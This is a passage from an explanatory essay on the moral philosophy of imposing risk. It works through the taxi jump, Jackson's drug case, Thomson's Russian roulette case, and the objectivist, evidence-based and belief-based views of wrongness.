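# Whether outcomes change the wrongness of imposing a risk

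## What it means to judge a risk before and after the outcome

Imposing a risk means exposing other people to some probability of harm, usually without their consent. People do this when they drive, prescribe drugs, test weapons or sell new technology, and most of the time no harm results. Some moral philosophers hold that the act may still have been wrong in those cases, while others think that an act's actual results settle whether it was right. They also disagree about whether a good result can justify a decision that looked reckless at the time.

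*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens an argument about companies that build AI with the example of a taxi ride. A passenger and two close family members are riding towards a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a waiting ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. In Häggström's version, the driver asks permission and the passenger politely declines.

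Suppose instead that the driver ignores the answer and accelerates. Either the car clears the gap and everyone arrives five minutes early, or it falls short and all four people die. The outcome depends on something no one in the car could have noticed before take-off, such as a gust of wind.

Hardly anyone would defend the jump that ends in the canal. The jump that ends in a safe landing is harder to judge, because we have to ask both whether it was still wrong and whether landing safely justifies the driver afterwards. A person could answer yes to both, holding that the driver did wrong at take-off and that success made up for it. The claim that a decision can become justified by how it turns out is called retrospective justification, or "vindication" in ordinary speech.

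The safe landing is a tempting defence because even a reckless jump like this one usually ends safely. If each of the four people had forty years left to live, a 1% chance of killing them all means an average loss of 0.01 × 4 × 40 = 1.6 years of life, for a gain of five minutes each, or twenty minutes in all. That is a terrible trade, yet the car lands safely 99 times in 100, and a driver would have to make 69 such jumps before a crash became more likely than not. An onlooker therefore learns almost nothing about the odds from a safe landing, since its probability was 0.99 if the risk was 1% and 1 if there was no risk at all.

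*On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) uses the term "pure risk" for an imposed risk that never turns into harm. Of the two jumps, only the one that lands imposes a pure risk. Nobody can apply the label in advance, because no one at the edge of the gap knows whether the jump will land. Judging a decision *ex ante* means judging it by what people could know before the outcome, and judging it *ex post* means judging it by what in fact happened. The passenger who declined was judging ex ante, and a relative who says afterwards "well, we made it" is judging ex post.

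Imposing a risk is not always wrong. Häggström would not object if the driver proposed a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of a fatal accident, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Even a large risk can be justified by a large enough benefit. If one passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital stood across the canal, the jump might be the best thing to do, but saving five minutes would justify very little risk. Philosophers therefore often ask whether an act is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it has a feature that counts against it but may be outweighed by stronger reasons.

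### Three senses of "wrong"

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* that people who disagree about such cases are often using the word "wrong" in different senses. His definitions of these senses all start from what is wrong "in the ordinary sense", which he leaves unexplained. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine goes through the definitions and proposes reading the ordinary sense as what "mustn't be done".

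An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true, and in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

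Two versions of the taxi driver show how the senses can differ. One accepts that there is a 1% chance of a crash and jumps anyway. The other is certain of landing safely, although the evidence in plain view supports the 1% figure. This comparison leaves aside the passenger's refusal for now.

| | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver accepts the 1%, car lands | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
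| Driver accepts the 1%, car crashes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Driver is certain of landing, car lands | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Driver is certain of landing, car crashes | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

The outcome changes only the fact-relative verdict. Someone who says "it was fine, they landed" and someone who says "it was an appalling thing to do" may both be right about the driver who accepted the 1% risk, because the first is judging by the facts and the second by the evidence.

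Two of the entries are open to doubt. The fact-relative verdict of "not wrong" depends on counting the future landing as a fact but not the 1% chance of death. H. A. Prichard, an early twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, would have agreed about the 1%, because he held that there are no probabilities in nature and that to call something likely is to describe one's own state of mind. Someone who thinks chances are real features of the world could reply that the driver exposed three passengers to a real 1% chance of death, and that this remains a morally relevant fact after the landing. The passenger's refusal raises a similar doubt, because it is also a fact, the driver knew about it, and overriding it may be wrong in every column however the car lands.

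The fact-relative verdict also differs from retrospective justification, though a defender of the driver might confuse the two. If the jump was right in the fact-relative sense, it was already right at take-off, and the landing only showed that it was. Retrospective justification is the stronger claim that the decision had no justification at take-off and gained one when the jump succeeded.

The three senses also don't correspond exactly to ex ante and ex post. Suppose the road surface at the lip of the bridge had a hidden crack. The crack was there before the jump, so it is one of the facts, but nobody judging the jump ex ante could have taken it into account. "Available evidence" is also imprecise, because evidence can be available to one person but not another. If the bridge operator had a gauge showing that the gap was already too wide, the jump was wrong given the operator's evidence,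 and possibly a lesser wrong, or a different one, given the driver's.

The Philosophers' Magazine has an example in which luck does even more for the agent than it does for the taxi driver. Someone takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun. Unknown to this person the candy contains a deadly poison, so the theft saves the child's life. The act was selfish, and wrong in the belief-relative sense, and it was also just what the facts called for. Now suppose a kinder person leaves the baby its treat, having noticed a label that warns of poison and failed to draw the obvious conclusion. That person acts well by their own beliefs and badly by the evidence. (Parfit later adds a fourth sense, for acts that the agent believes to be wrong. It covers people whose moral beliefs are mistaken, whereas the other senses deal with mistakes about the facts.)

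The essay considers and rejects the idea that "wrong" has a single meaning, which people use to ask different questions, such as whether an act would be wrong given all the facts, given what the agent believes, or given the evidence available to her. "Given" here has to mean "given only", and the essay argues that this phrase has no clear meaning because no fact creates an obligation by itself. For example, we might say that, given only that someone promised to do something, she ought to do it. But whether the promise binds her also depends on whether she made it freely or under duress. Theorists are then left with Parfit's long list of senses or an improvised set of critical adjectives, and the essay finds neither satisfactory. These proposals differ over how to phrase the verdicts, but they all start from the observation that an act can be open to criticism even though it was in fact the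 right thing to do.

### Five judgements that everyday speech runs together

People also use "wrong" for judgements that are not about the act. A person who hears about the taxi and says "that was wrong" might mean that the act was wrong, that the driver is blameworthy, that the driver wronged the passengers, that the outcome was bad, or that the driver owes compensation or deserves punishment. These judgements go together so often that people seldom distinguish them, but any of them can be true when another is false.

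A bad outcome can happen even if nobody does anything wrong. For example, the driver could wait at the barrier, and a mast from the passing ship could fall on the car and kill four people.

Blameworthiness is a judgement on the agent, and an agent can be blameless for a wrong act or blameworthy for one that isn't wrong. A driver might cross a lowered bridge on a green light when the span is about to fall because of a fault that no inspection could have found. Her act is wrong in the fact-relative sense, but it would be odd to blame her for it. The candy thief, by contrast, is blameworthy for an act that saved a life.

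Saying that the driver *wronged* someone means that a particular person has a complaint against him. A man who jumps the gap alone in his own car, over an empty canal, may be doing something wrong, for example because he has children at home, but he doesn't wrong any passenger. If three people in the back have said no, each of them seems to have their own complaint.

Whether such a complaint entitles anyone to money is a separate question. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) argue that a person who exposes another to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk morally wrongs that person, whatever the consequences. Yet under current negligence doctrine, the wronged person has no claim unless the risk materialises. Adar and Perry think this makes the law internally inconsistent, since its requirements of a duty and of unreasonable conduct suggest that negligence should be actionable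 on its own, and they want to abolish the requirement of harm. One could accept their moral premise and still oppose the reform, for instance because compensation exists to make good a loss and the lucky passengers have lost nothing. Compensation can also be due where nobody acted wrongly. The driver with the dying passenger may be right to smash through the barrier and may still owe the city for it. Punishment is a separate question too, since a court can fine the taxi driver for dangerous driving even though everyone got home.

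*The Morality of Risk and Harm* takes this kind of sorting further. It is a short reply to Maheshwari, who asked whether it is morally wrong to expose others to a risk of harm if no one ends up harmed. According to the reply, this is puzzling only because it mixes two questions. Exposing people to risk concerns how to act under uncertainty, before anyone knows the outcome, while who ends up harmed concerns how to deal with the consequences once the outcome is known. If "wrong" means "responsible for the harm that occurred", the answer is trivially no, because no harm occurred. On this view, there is no broader sense of "wrong" to which both the risk and the outcome matter.

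That does settle some arguments, in which one person is talking about the decision and another about the damages, but it is less clear that it settles all of them. Many people feel pulled both ways even when the question is only whether the driver who crashed deserves more blame than the driver who landed. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. An answer about blame would still leave open whether the passengers who landed have a complaint, or whether the driver should have made the jump.

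### Moore, Prichard and Ross

Philosophers argued over these distinctions long before Parfit named them. In 1912 G. E. Moore defended the view that whether an act is right or wrong always depends on its actual consequences. He knew the obvious objection that someone might take all possible care and pick the course that every indication favours, only for an unforeseeable accident to spoil it. He replied that this person acted wrongly but is not to blame. He also accepted the reverse, that a man may deserve the strongest moral condemnation for choosing an act that is in fact right, and admitted that this was a paradox. On this view the taxi driver who lands has acted rightly, provided nothing worse came of arriving early, but deserves severe blame because of what the driver could foresee. Broad (1914) compared this theory with Bertrand Russell's, which brings in the probable consequences of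 an act, and called Moore's simpler and, at first sight, much more paradoxical.

Prichard moved the other way in his 1932 lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact", where he grounded duty in the agent's own view of the situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, one of his reasons was that if duties depended on what our actions will really bring about, we would hardly ever know what our duty was, which he found unbearable. He also gave the example of a driver about to come out of a side road onto a main road. If duty depends on the facts, she has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic, and on finding the road empty she ought to conclude that she was mistaken in thinking she had to slow down. Prichard thought this conflicts with the way people think about precautions of every kind. He also held that a person can only be obliged to set herself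 to bring something about, since whether she succeeds is never wholly up to her.

W. D. Ross says in *The General Nature of What Is Right* (1939), a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics*, that Prichard's lecture changed his mind. He had earlier believed that a man who promises to return a book has done his duty if the book arrives, and only then, however carefully or carelessly he posted it. He used to soften this by calling the careful sender's act morally better than the careless one's. He now wrote that nobody would say a driver did right in taking a corner fast, thinking a car might well be coming, just because the road turned out to be clear.

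Ross then separated three things that "right" might mean: the effort that suits the actual circumstances, the effort that suits the circumstances as the agent takes them to be, and the effort that the agent *thinks* suits them. These correspond fairly closely to Parfit's fact-relative, belief-relative and moral-belief-relative senses. Ross held that duty is the last of them. His list omits the evidence-relative sense, which matters in the case of the driver who is certain of landing. Ross requires an agent to think a question through as fully as the available time allows before acting. But if the driver has done that and is still certain, then on Ross's account he has a duty to jump, even though the passengers have a far better grasp of the odds.

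## A doctor choosing between drugs: which facts decide whether an act is wrong

Moore could say that Prichard's driver does nothing wrong by failing to slow down when the road is empty, though she may still be to blame. In 1991 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published an example that is much harder to answer this way.

Jill is a physician, and her patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She can choose between three drugs. Drug A will give him partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. (Philosophers who retell the story sometimes swap the letters. Here A is always the safe drug.)

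Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 80 and John's death −1,000. A drug's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For drug B this is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, and it is the same for drug C.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value | Chance of being the best drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0% |
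| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 50% |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 | 50% |

Drug A is by far the most sensible choice, even though it is certain not to be the best drug for John. A doctor who always did whatever was most likely to be best would choose at random between the two drugs that might kill John.

The exact numbers matter little. Jill would have to be more than 98% sure that B was the cure before it became a better bet than A. At even odds, A stays ahead as long as the bad result is worth less than 60, so the bad result doesn't have to be a death. The American philosopher Michael Zimmerman (2007) describes a driving version of the example in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*. A doctor is driving to a patient who needs help and comes to a fork. Route A takes 30 minutes. Of routes B and C, one takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but the doctor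 doesn't know which. Guessing between B and C would take 72.5 minutes on average and save at most five minutes compared with A.

Now suppose that Jill gives John drug B and he recovers completely. In the fact-relative sense, she did nothing wrong, and giving him any other drug would have been wrong. In the evidence-relative sense, she acted wrongly, because she took an even chance of killing him to cure a skin complaint. In the belief-relative sense, she acted wrongly if she believed the odds were even, but not if a hunch had made her certain that B was the cure.

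If Jill believes the odds are even and gives John drug A, she acts rightly by her evidence and her beliefs but wrongly by the facts. Judged by the facts alone, then, a doctor who gambles and wins does better than one who takes care. Similarly, a taxi driver who waits at the lifting bridge may be wasting everyone's time because the jump would have succeeded. But the driver doesn't know that, whereas Jill knows when she chooses drug A that another drug would be better for John.

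### Knowingly choosing what the facts make wrong

Zimmerman used to think that an act's wrongness depends on the facts, a position philosophers call objectivism. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), he says that Jackson's example changed his mind, and admits that he had known the example for several years before he saw its force.

Zimmerman's argument starts from the morally conscientious person, who never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong all things considered. A conscientious Jill would give John drug A without hesitation. But according to the objectivism he has in mind, it is wrong to choose any option but the one that is in fact best, and Jill knows that A isn't the best. If this view were true, she would knowingly be doing wrong, which a conscientious person doesn't do. Zimmerman concludes that giving drug A is not wrong and that objectivism is false.

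A review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* uses a simpler case to explain why the argument needs all three drugs. A doctor can prescribe penicillin for an annoying condition or do nothing, and for all she knows, the penicillin could be a cure or a poison. It is in fact a cure, so objectivists have to say that she ought to prescribe it, which sounds odd. But if she withholds it, she doesn't knowingly do wrong, because she has no idea which choice is right. Moore's separation of wrongness from blame works well enough for this case, but it helps less with Jackson's, where the doctor has a safe option and knows that it isn't the best one.

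In a similar example from Derek Parfit, floodwater is rising towards ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the miners' shaft would save all ten, but blocking the other would drown them all. If the rescuer leaves both shafts open, the water will divide between them and kill one miner. Leaving them open therefore saves nine people for certain, while blocking a shaft at random saves five on average. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, traces this type of case to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980).

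This case is even harder for objectivists than Jill's. Jill's careful choice leaves John with a mild rash, but the careful rescuer lets a person die whom she could have saved by blocking the right shaft. An objectivist has to call that a serious wrong.

### Graham's defence: minor wrongs and grave ones

The philosopher Peter Graham has defended objectivism against arguments of this kind since 2010. His example "Switch", from *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), illustrates the basic disagreement. Chen can turn on a light to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that nothing else will happen. In fact, someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people.

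Many people feel that Chen does nothing wrong by flipping the switch. Graham replies that she acts wrongly but blamelessly, like someone who takes another person's identical jacket by mistake. He adds that Chen would be blameworthy for leaving the light off because, as far as she knew, she would be refusing to do a small favour that required no sacrifice. Objectivists who separate wrongness from blame this sharply can largely resist an appeal to intuition alone.

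Jackson's case calls for more than this, because Jill knows that drug A isn't the best option. Graham therefore argued in his 2010 paper "In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation" that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do wrong. Killing John would be a far more serious wrong than failing to cure him completely. A conscientious person cares most about avoiding serious wrongs, so Jill will commit the minor wrong of giving drug A rather than risk killing him.

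Suppose we measure the seriousness of a wrong by how far the act falls short of the best one available. Drug A falls short by 20 for certain. Drug B falls short by either 0 or 1,100, which is 550 on average. A doctor who wants to minimise the expected seriousness of her wrongdoing will therefore give A. On this measure, she will always choose the same act as someone who maximises expected value, because an act's expected shortfall is the expected value of the best option minus the expected value of that act.

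Zimmerman has argued that Graham's objectivism differs from his own view only in terminology. On the measure just described, the two views do require the same choice from Jill in every case. Graham could separate them by counting killing as a graver wrong than failing to prevent an equally large loss, but Zimmerman could then include the same difference in the values he assigns to Jill's options.

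The terminology still matters somewhat. According to the review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, objectivists can answer as Graham does, but it would be odd for Jill to think "I know this is wrong" while giving her patient a harmless drug.

Smith raises a different objection, that objectivism is a claim about which acts are right given the facts and doesn't cover how to act under risk. An objectivist who agrees that Jill ought to give drug A must therefore explain where that "ought" comes from. In 2010 Graham called it a pragmatic "ought", which concerns what serves a person's goals given her preferences and her estimates of the odds. He has since compared it to the "ought" the devil might use in choosing to cause a plague instead of an earthquake because the plague would bring more suffering.

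Smith replies that we would say Jill ought to give John drug A even if she had no interest in acting morally, so the "ought" can't depend on her own goals. Graham later revised his account so that the relevant goals are those of a morally conscientious person, whatever Jill's own goals are. Smith thinks this makes the "ought" moral after all, because it rests on a moral ideal. She also finds it awkward that he rejects the idea of two moral "oughts" because a person deciding what to do needs a single answer, yet accepts both an objective and a subjective pragmatic "ought".

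Richard Yetter Chappell doubts that conscientious people aim to avoid wrongdoing. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), he describes someone who will soon be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and who has good reason to expect that she will wrongly help only a little. She then learns that, through no fault of her own, she may lose the ability to help at all. If that happens, she will permissibly do nothing. Someone whose ultimate aim was to avoid acting wrongly would have a reason to welcome this news, but a good person would be sorry to hear it. Chappell concludes that a conscientious person cares about how good her choices are, which is a matter of degree. If he is right, Jill gives drug A because she is worried about John, and she doesn't need to compare how serious different wrongs are.

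### Advice from someone who knows more

Objectivists also have a positive argument, from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose that a pharmacist knows that B is the cure, sees Jill reaching for drug A, and says "You ought to give him B." This seems true. But until the pharmacist speaks, Jill's evidence favours A, so if what she ought to do depended on her evidence, the pharmacist would seem to have said something false. We would naturally say that the pharmacist knew what Jill ought to do and Jill didn't. In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) also doesn't allow the reply that "ought" has a second meaning here, because according to Zimmerman she holds that it has only one sense in giving advice.

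A defender of the evidence view can reply that the pharmacist's remark changes Jill's evidence. Before she hears it, she ought to give A, and afterwards she ought to give B, so the advice is true by the time she acts on it. The review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* describes an awkward consequence of this reply. Suppose the pharmacist is malicious and tells Jill to give John drug C, and she has every reason to trust him. Her evidence then favours C, so on this view she ought to give C, and the pharmacist's advice is true even though the drug will kill John. Most people would think the pharmacist had only one correct answer to give.

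I think Chappell's response is more damaging to the objectivists because its argument depends on advisers who know more than Jill but not everything.

Suppose a laboratory test has raised the pharmacist's confidence that B is the cure from 50% to 90%. The expected value of B is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, still far below A's 80. A sensible pharmacist would tell Jill that she ought to give A, despite knowing that A isn't the best drug. At 99%, the expected value of B rises to 89, so the pharmacist would tell her that she ought to give B, even though it might kill John.

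In both cases, the pharmacist does not report which drug is in fact best. The advice depends on the adviser's evidence, and it matches the facts only when the adviser knows all of them. This removes most of the support that advice seemed to give objectivism. This point doesn't help Zimmerman much either, since he ties Jill's obligation to her own evidence, not the pharmacist's. Chappell concludes that no fixed fact settles which evidence is relevant, so the correct answer to "What should Jill do?" depends on who is assessing her.

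In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) defends the view that obligation depends on the agent's limited perspective. He accepts that this view has to explain advice and how people deliberate when they hope to get better evidence before they act. But he thinks objectivists have the worse problem, because they can't account for how "ought" guides people.

### Evidence or belief

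Zimmerman's own position, the Prospective View, is that a person ought to choose the option that is most reasonable given the evidence available to her. This is often the option with the greatest expected value, though Zimmerman also allows for uncertainty about values. Jill might know exactly what each drug will do and still be unsure how much the results matter. He accepts the disturbing consequence that someone with badly distorted moral evidence, perhaps from a skewed upbringing, could be morally obliged to commit great evil.

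The view also needs an account of "available" evidence. Suppose a leaflet in Jill's desk drawer identifies the cure, but she hasn't read it. Zimmerman distinguishes the evidence available to a person from the evidence she uses, but a review of *Living with Uncertainty* quotes him conceding "with considerable chagrin" that he has little to say about what makes evidence available, which the reviewer considers a serious gap. Zimmerman does address the failure to look for evidence in his example of the fork in the road. The doctor may have been obliged to find out earlier where the roadworks were, but if she didn't, she still ought to take the safe route.

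Smith then found a case that challenges the Prospective View in the same way that Jackson's challenges objectivism. Harry has to treat a patient immediately and has three options. Each might work, but the patient might lose a foot with option E, the left hand with option F or the right hand with option G, and each loss is worse than the one before. Harry's evidence determines how probable each result is, but he hasn't had time to work out the probabilities. A reliable colleague tells him only that E is not the best option given that evidence. A conscientious Harry would still choose E, because he can't tell whether F or G is the best option and either could lead to a worse loss than E could. He would then knowingly do what the Prospective View counts as wrong.

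The review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* reports that Zimmerman accepted this and now holds that a person's obligations depend on the justified beliefs she has actually formed, not on everything her evidence supports. Harry hasn't formed any justified belief about the probabilities, so he may choose E.

The reviewer thinks this revision has serious drawbacks. It implies that someone who borrows a book and forgets about it may no longer have an obligation to return it. According to Zimmerman, Harry changes his obligation when he finally does his calculations and finds that F was the best option, though it would be natural to say that he has discovered what he ought to have done. The reviewer objects that conscientious people investigate to better understand the obligations they already have.

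By this point Zimmerman has moved closer to the belief view of Prichard and the later Ross, though he still requires the beliefs to be justified. The simplest belief view is that a person ought to do whatever she believes to be best. This fails in Jackson's case for the same reason objectivism does, since Jill believes that drug A is not the best. Defenders of the belief view have to say instead that she ought to choose the best bet by her own estimate of the odds. Jackson's position was roughly this, though Graham classes it as a mixed view because Jackson relied on the agent's beliefs about the ordinary facts but not on her beliefs about the value of the outcomes.

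Zimmerman raises several objections to the belief view. If a person knew it to be true, she could hardly be mistaken about her obligations, and a conscientious person would have no reason to inquire into them. Worse, she could make any act right, however vile, by believing it to be the best option. In a milder case, the doctor with a hunch is certain that B is the cure, and it kills John. On the belief view, she did what she ought to have done. John's family would want to say that she should have known better, but that criticism requires a standard independent of what she believed.

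### Whether Parfit's distinctions settle the question

Parfit would say that much of this disagreement is unnecessary. In a passage quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, he recommends using "wrong" in all the senses he distinguishes, because people who use only some of them will miss important truths and may disagree needlessly. On this approach, giving drug A is wrong in the fact-relative sense and right in the evidence-relative sense, and there is no further fact about whether it is wrong.

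Zimmerman thinks that she does. He imagines a version of the case in which the facts favour one drug, Jill's beliefs another and the evidence a third. She asks a well-informed adviser what she ought to do, and the adviser names three drugs, one for each sense of "ought". Jill complains that she can't act on all three, and wants to know which "ought" really counts. Zimmerman notes that Ross saw the problem too, and asked which of the two acts we ought to do as soon as he had distinguished objective from subjective rightness. Graham disagrees with Zimmerman about the answer, but both think that a conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking one question.

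Parfit's definitions are also less useful in Jackson's case than they first appear. The evidence-relative sense corrects for beliefs that don't fit the evidence, but Jill's beliefs about the drugs fit her evidence and are true, though incomplete. So giving drug A is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if and only if it is wrong in the ordinary sense, which Parfit leaves undefined. To get the expected answer, we have to assume that a 50% risk of death already counts towards wrongness in the ordinary sense, and a strict objectivist would reject that assumption.

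A pluralist can still answer Jill by giving the different senses different jobs. For Chappell, the objective "ought" picks out the choice an ideal observer would hope for, and the subjective or rational "ought" picks out the wisest choice given the available evidence. Jill needs the subjective "ought" when deciding what to do, because she can't follow an instruction to give John the cure without knowing which drug that is. Smith reaches a similar result with a two-level moral theory. The upper level contains principles about what is objectively right, such as "maximise value", and the lower level contains guides for people who lack information, such as "maximise expected value".

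Graham denies that this need for guidance counts against objectivism. He compares Jill with a purely selfish person who comes to believe that only pleasure and pain affect how well her life goes. The selfish person can combine that belief with a reasonable decision theory to choose under uncertainty, even though the belief is about well-being and not about her evidence. Jill can likewise combine an objective moral theory with a decision theory and choose drug A.

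So Graham, Smith, Chappell and Zimmerman would all have Jill give John drug A. Parfit's distinctions help explain why they can agree on this while disagreeing about what is wrong, but the distinctions don't by themselves settle what she should do. To settle that, a pluralist has to add that decisions should follow the evidence-relative sense of "wrong", or something close to it, and the argument for adding this is the one Zimmerman makes against objectivism.

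Although Zimmerman insists on a single moral "ought", he holds that obligation depends on evidence, while blame depends on whether the agent believed she was doing wrong. The doctor who gives B on a confident hunch therefore acts wrongly but may be blameless. According to the review of *Living with Uncertainty*, he would blame her only if her ignorance resulted from something she believed was wrong when she did it, such as skipping a check she knew she ought to make. He also thinks a person can be to blame without having done anything wrong. For example, a doctor would be to blame if she gave drug A while sincerely believing that morality required her to gamble.

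A doctor who knows the odds and knows that she shouldn't gamble, but gives B anyway, is open to blame on all of these views even if John recovers. Moore and Graham can say that she did the right thing but still blame her for how she chose. Zimmerman thinks that she also acted wrongly. He imagines the doctor at the fork tossing a coin, happening to take the fast route and reaching her patient early. He thinks that the patient could reasonably be very angry with her on learning how she had chosen.

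## Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger: a wrong that leaves no injury

Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper "Imposing Risks" (1986) describes a case in which the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Later writers have retold it many times, and the version here combines their retellings. Bill finds Joe, a stranger, asleep. For fun, he puts a bullet in one of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to Joe's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. Joe stays asleep and never learns what happened, and Bill never plays again.

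Nearly everyone says that Bill acted wrongly, and many would add that he wronged Joe in particular. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that no amount of pleasure could justify what Bill did, that a bystander could have used force to stop him, and that the state could punish him for it. (This is a different Smith from the one who discussed Jill's drugs.)

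It is much harder to say why Bill acted wrongly. Thomson pointed out that if there is no bullet under the firing pin, Bill doesn't harm Joe, so harm can't explain the wrong. If Bill had confessed the next morning, Joe might have lost sleep, bought a lock for his door or moved house. But as Bowen (2022) says of a similar case in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, those harms come later and might never come at all. Here they never do, because Joe doesn't find out.

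### Whether the risk itself harms Joe

Some philosophers answer that Bill did harm Joe, because being at risk is itself a harm. Bowen rejects this view but admits it would be convenient if true. Many people think that the law may restrict what people do in order to prevent harm to others, that a right is stronger when breaking it does more harm, and that force used in defence must be proportionate to the harm it averts. If the risk to Joe is a harm, these ideas apply to Bill without any new theory.

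The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein defended this answer in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003). She argued that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on someone lowers their welfare. Joe would much rather not have people play roulette with his life. On Finkelstein's view, Bill made Joe worse off by thwarting that preference, even though Joe slept through it.

Bowen's reply depends on why Joe wants to avoid the risk. Suppose one person can pick an apple from the ground, while another needs a ladder and finds one nearby. Both get their apple. The second person has also satisfied a desire for a ladder, but her life hasn't gone any better, since she wanted the ladder only to get the apple. Similarly, Joe presumably wants to avoid the risk of a bullet because he wants to avoid the bullet, and he did avoid it. Finkelstein's theory may be right about someone who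 hates being at risk for its own sake, but it would be strange if the wrongness of Bill's act depended on which kind of person he found asleep. Zhou defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs* while conceding that it is widely unpopular.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, appeals to dignity instead. In one of her examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, and a car gets in the way. The mother is untouched, but Placani holds that she is worse off because her daughter has made her a target and so denied her equal moral worth. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd argued that it is circular to call the risking of a wrong a wrong. Placani can answer that the daughter risks one harm, her mother's death, by inflicting another, the insult to her mother's dignity.

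Placani concentrates on people who raise the chance of harm because they want the harm. Bill doesn't quite fit, since he wants a thrill and may be hoping that Joe survives. But she allows that reckless acts can also damage dignity, and using Joe's life for amusement seems a good candidate.

This explanation seems to make the risk itself irrelevant. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, points out that the insult would be the same if the gun could not have killed anyone, provided the person holding it believed that it could. Bill's conduct therefore offends against Joe's dignity whether or not there is any real probability of death. Bowen also objects that gambling with Joe's life is disrespectful because Bill owes it to Joe not to do it, so the disrespect can't be the source of that duty.

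Maheshwari's 2021 paper gives the harm theory a more limited role. Risk can be harmful through its effects, such as distress, and that harm helps explain why imposing the risk was wrong. But Maheshwari argues that neither thwarted preferences nor lost autonomy makes risk harmful in itself. The harm theory therefore helps explain why it is wrong to impose a risk on people who lie awake worrying about it, but not why it was wrong to impose one on Joe.

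### The options a risk takes away

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, makes the appeal to autonomy. Following Joseph Raz, he thinks that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of acceptable options, and that imposing a risk on people narrows that range. If someone lays a trap on a path, for example, people can no longer walk that way safely, even if nobody steps in it or knows it is there. Oberdiek also discusses a bullet that whizzes past the head of someone who never notices it. One step to the left would have killed the person, who was therefore not free to move safely at that moment.

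This view fits Joe's case badly, though it is plausible for paths and traps, because Joe was asleep and had no use for any option that Bill might have removed. Placani makes the same point with a victim in a coma, and Bowen with a baby, who has no autonomy to lose yet. Firing a revolver at either of them for fun is surely no better than firing it at a healthy adult who is awake.

A defender of Oberdiek could say that Bill threatened all of Joe's later choices, since Joe could have made none of them if he had died. Bowen accepts that Bill threatened these choices but denies that he took any of them away. Suppose someone is choosing between two doors, each leading to further choices, and a stranger has secretly locked door B. The choice between the doors isn't real, but a person who goes through door A still has all the choices behind it. Similarly, Joe still had all his options when he woke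 up.

Even if the theory could account for sleeping victims, it would still seem to miss what makes imposing a risk wrong. Placani imagines the victim of an attempted murder explaining what was terrible about it. She would probably say that someone tried to kill her and might have succeeded, and she would hardly think to complain that stepping to the left had become dangerous.

Parr and Slavny (2019) raise a more general objection in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, which they also direct at the harm theory. If an act is wrong, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and this seems true whatever makes the act wrong. For example, if it is wrong to burn down an ancient forest, it is wrong to play with matches there in a dry summer. Someone can believe this without thinking that the forest has autonomy, or even that losing it would harm anyone. Theories that start from autonomy or harm don't account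 for this general link between the wrongness of an act and the wrongness of risking it.

### A right against risk

Stephen Perry agrees with the critics that risk is not a harm. On his view, Joe has a basic interest in not being injured and a derived interest in not being put at risk of injury. Bill set back only the derived interest, which didn't harm Joe but could still wrong him, because that interest is important enough to support a right. David McCarthy argued in 1997 for a right against risk that rests directly on the interest in not being harmed. Thomson saw the appeal of such a right but didn't think people have one.

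The obvious worry is that almost everything people do puts someone at risk. When a woman makes toast, she has perhaps one chance in several billion of starting a fire that kills her neighbour. McCarthy accepts that she infringes the neighbour's right, but thinks people may infringe rights for good enough reasons. For instance, a man who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from someone else's supply without asking. Martin Smith finds this hard to apply to toast, because a right can't be worth much if the wish for toast is enough to outweigh it.

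Suppose people have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. Bill could stay below the threshold by collecting 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, loading a single bullet into one of them, picking a revolver at random and firing it at Joe. The chance of killing Joe would be one in 600,000. A bystander would surely still be permitted to knock the gun out of Bill's hand.

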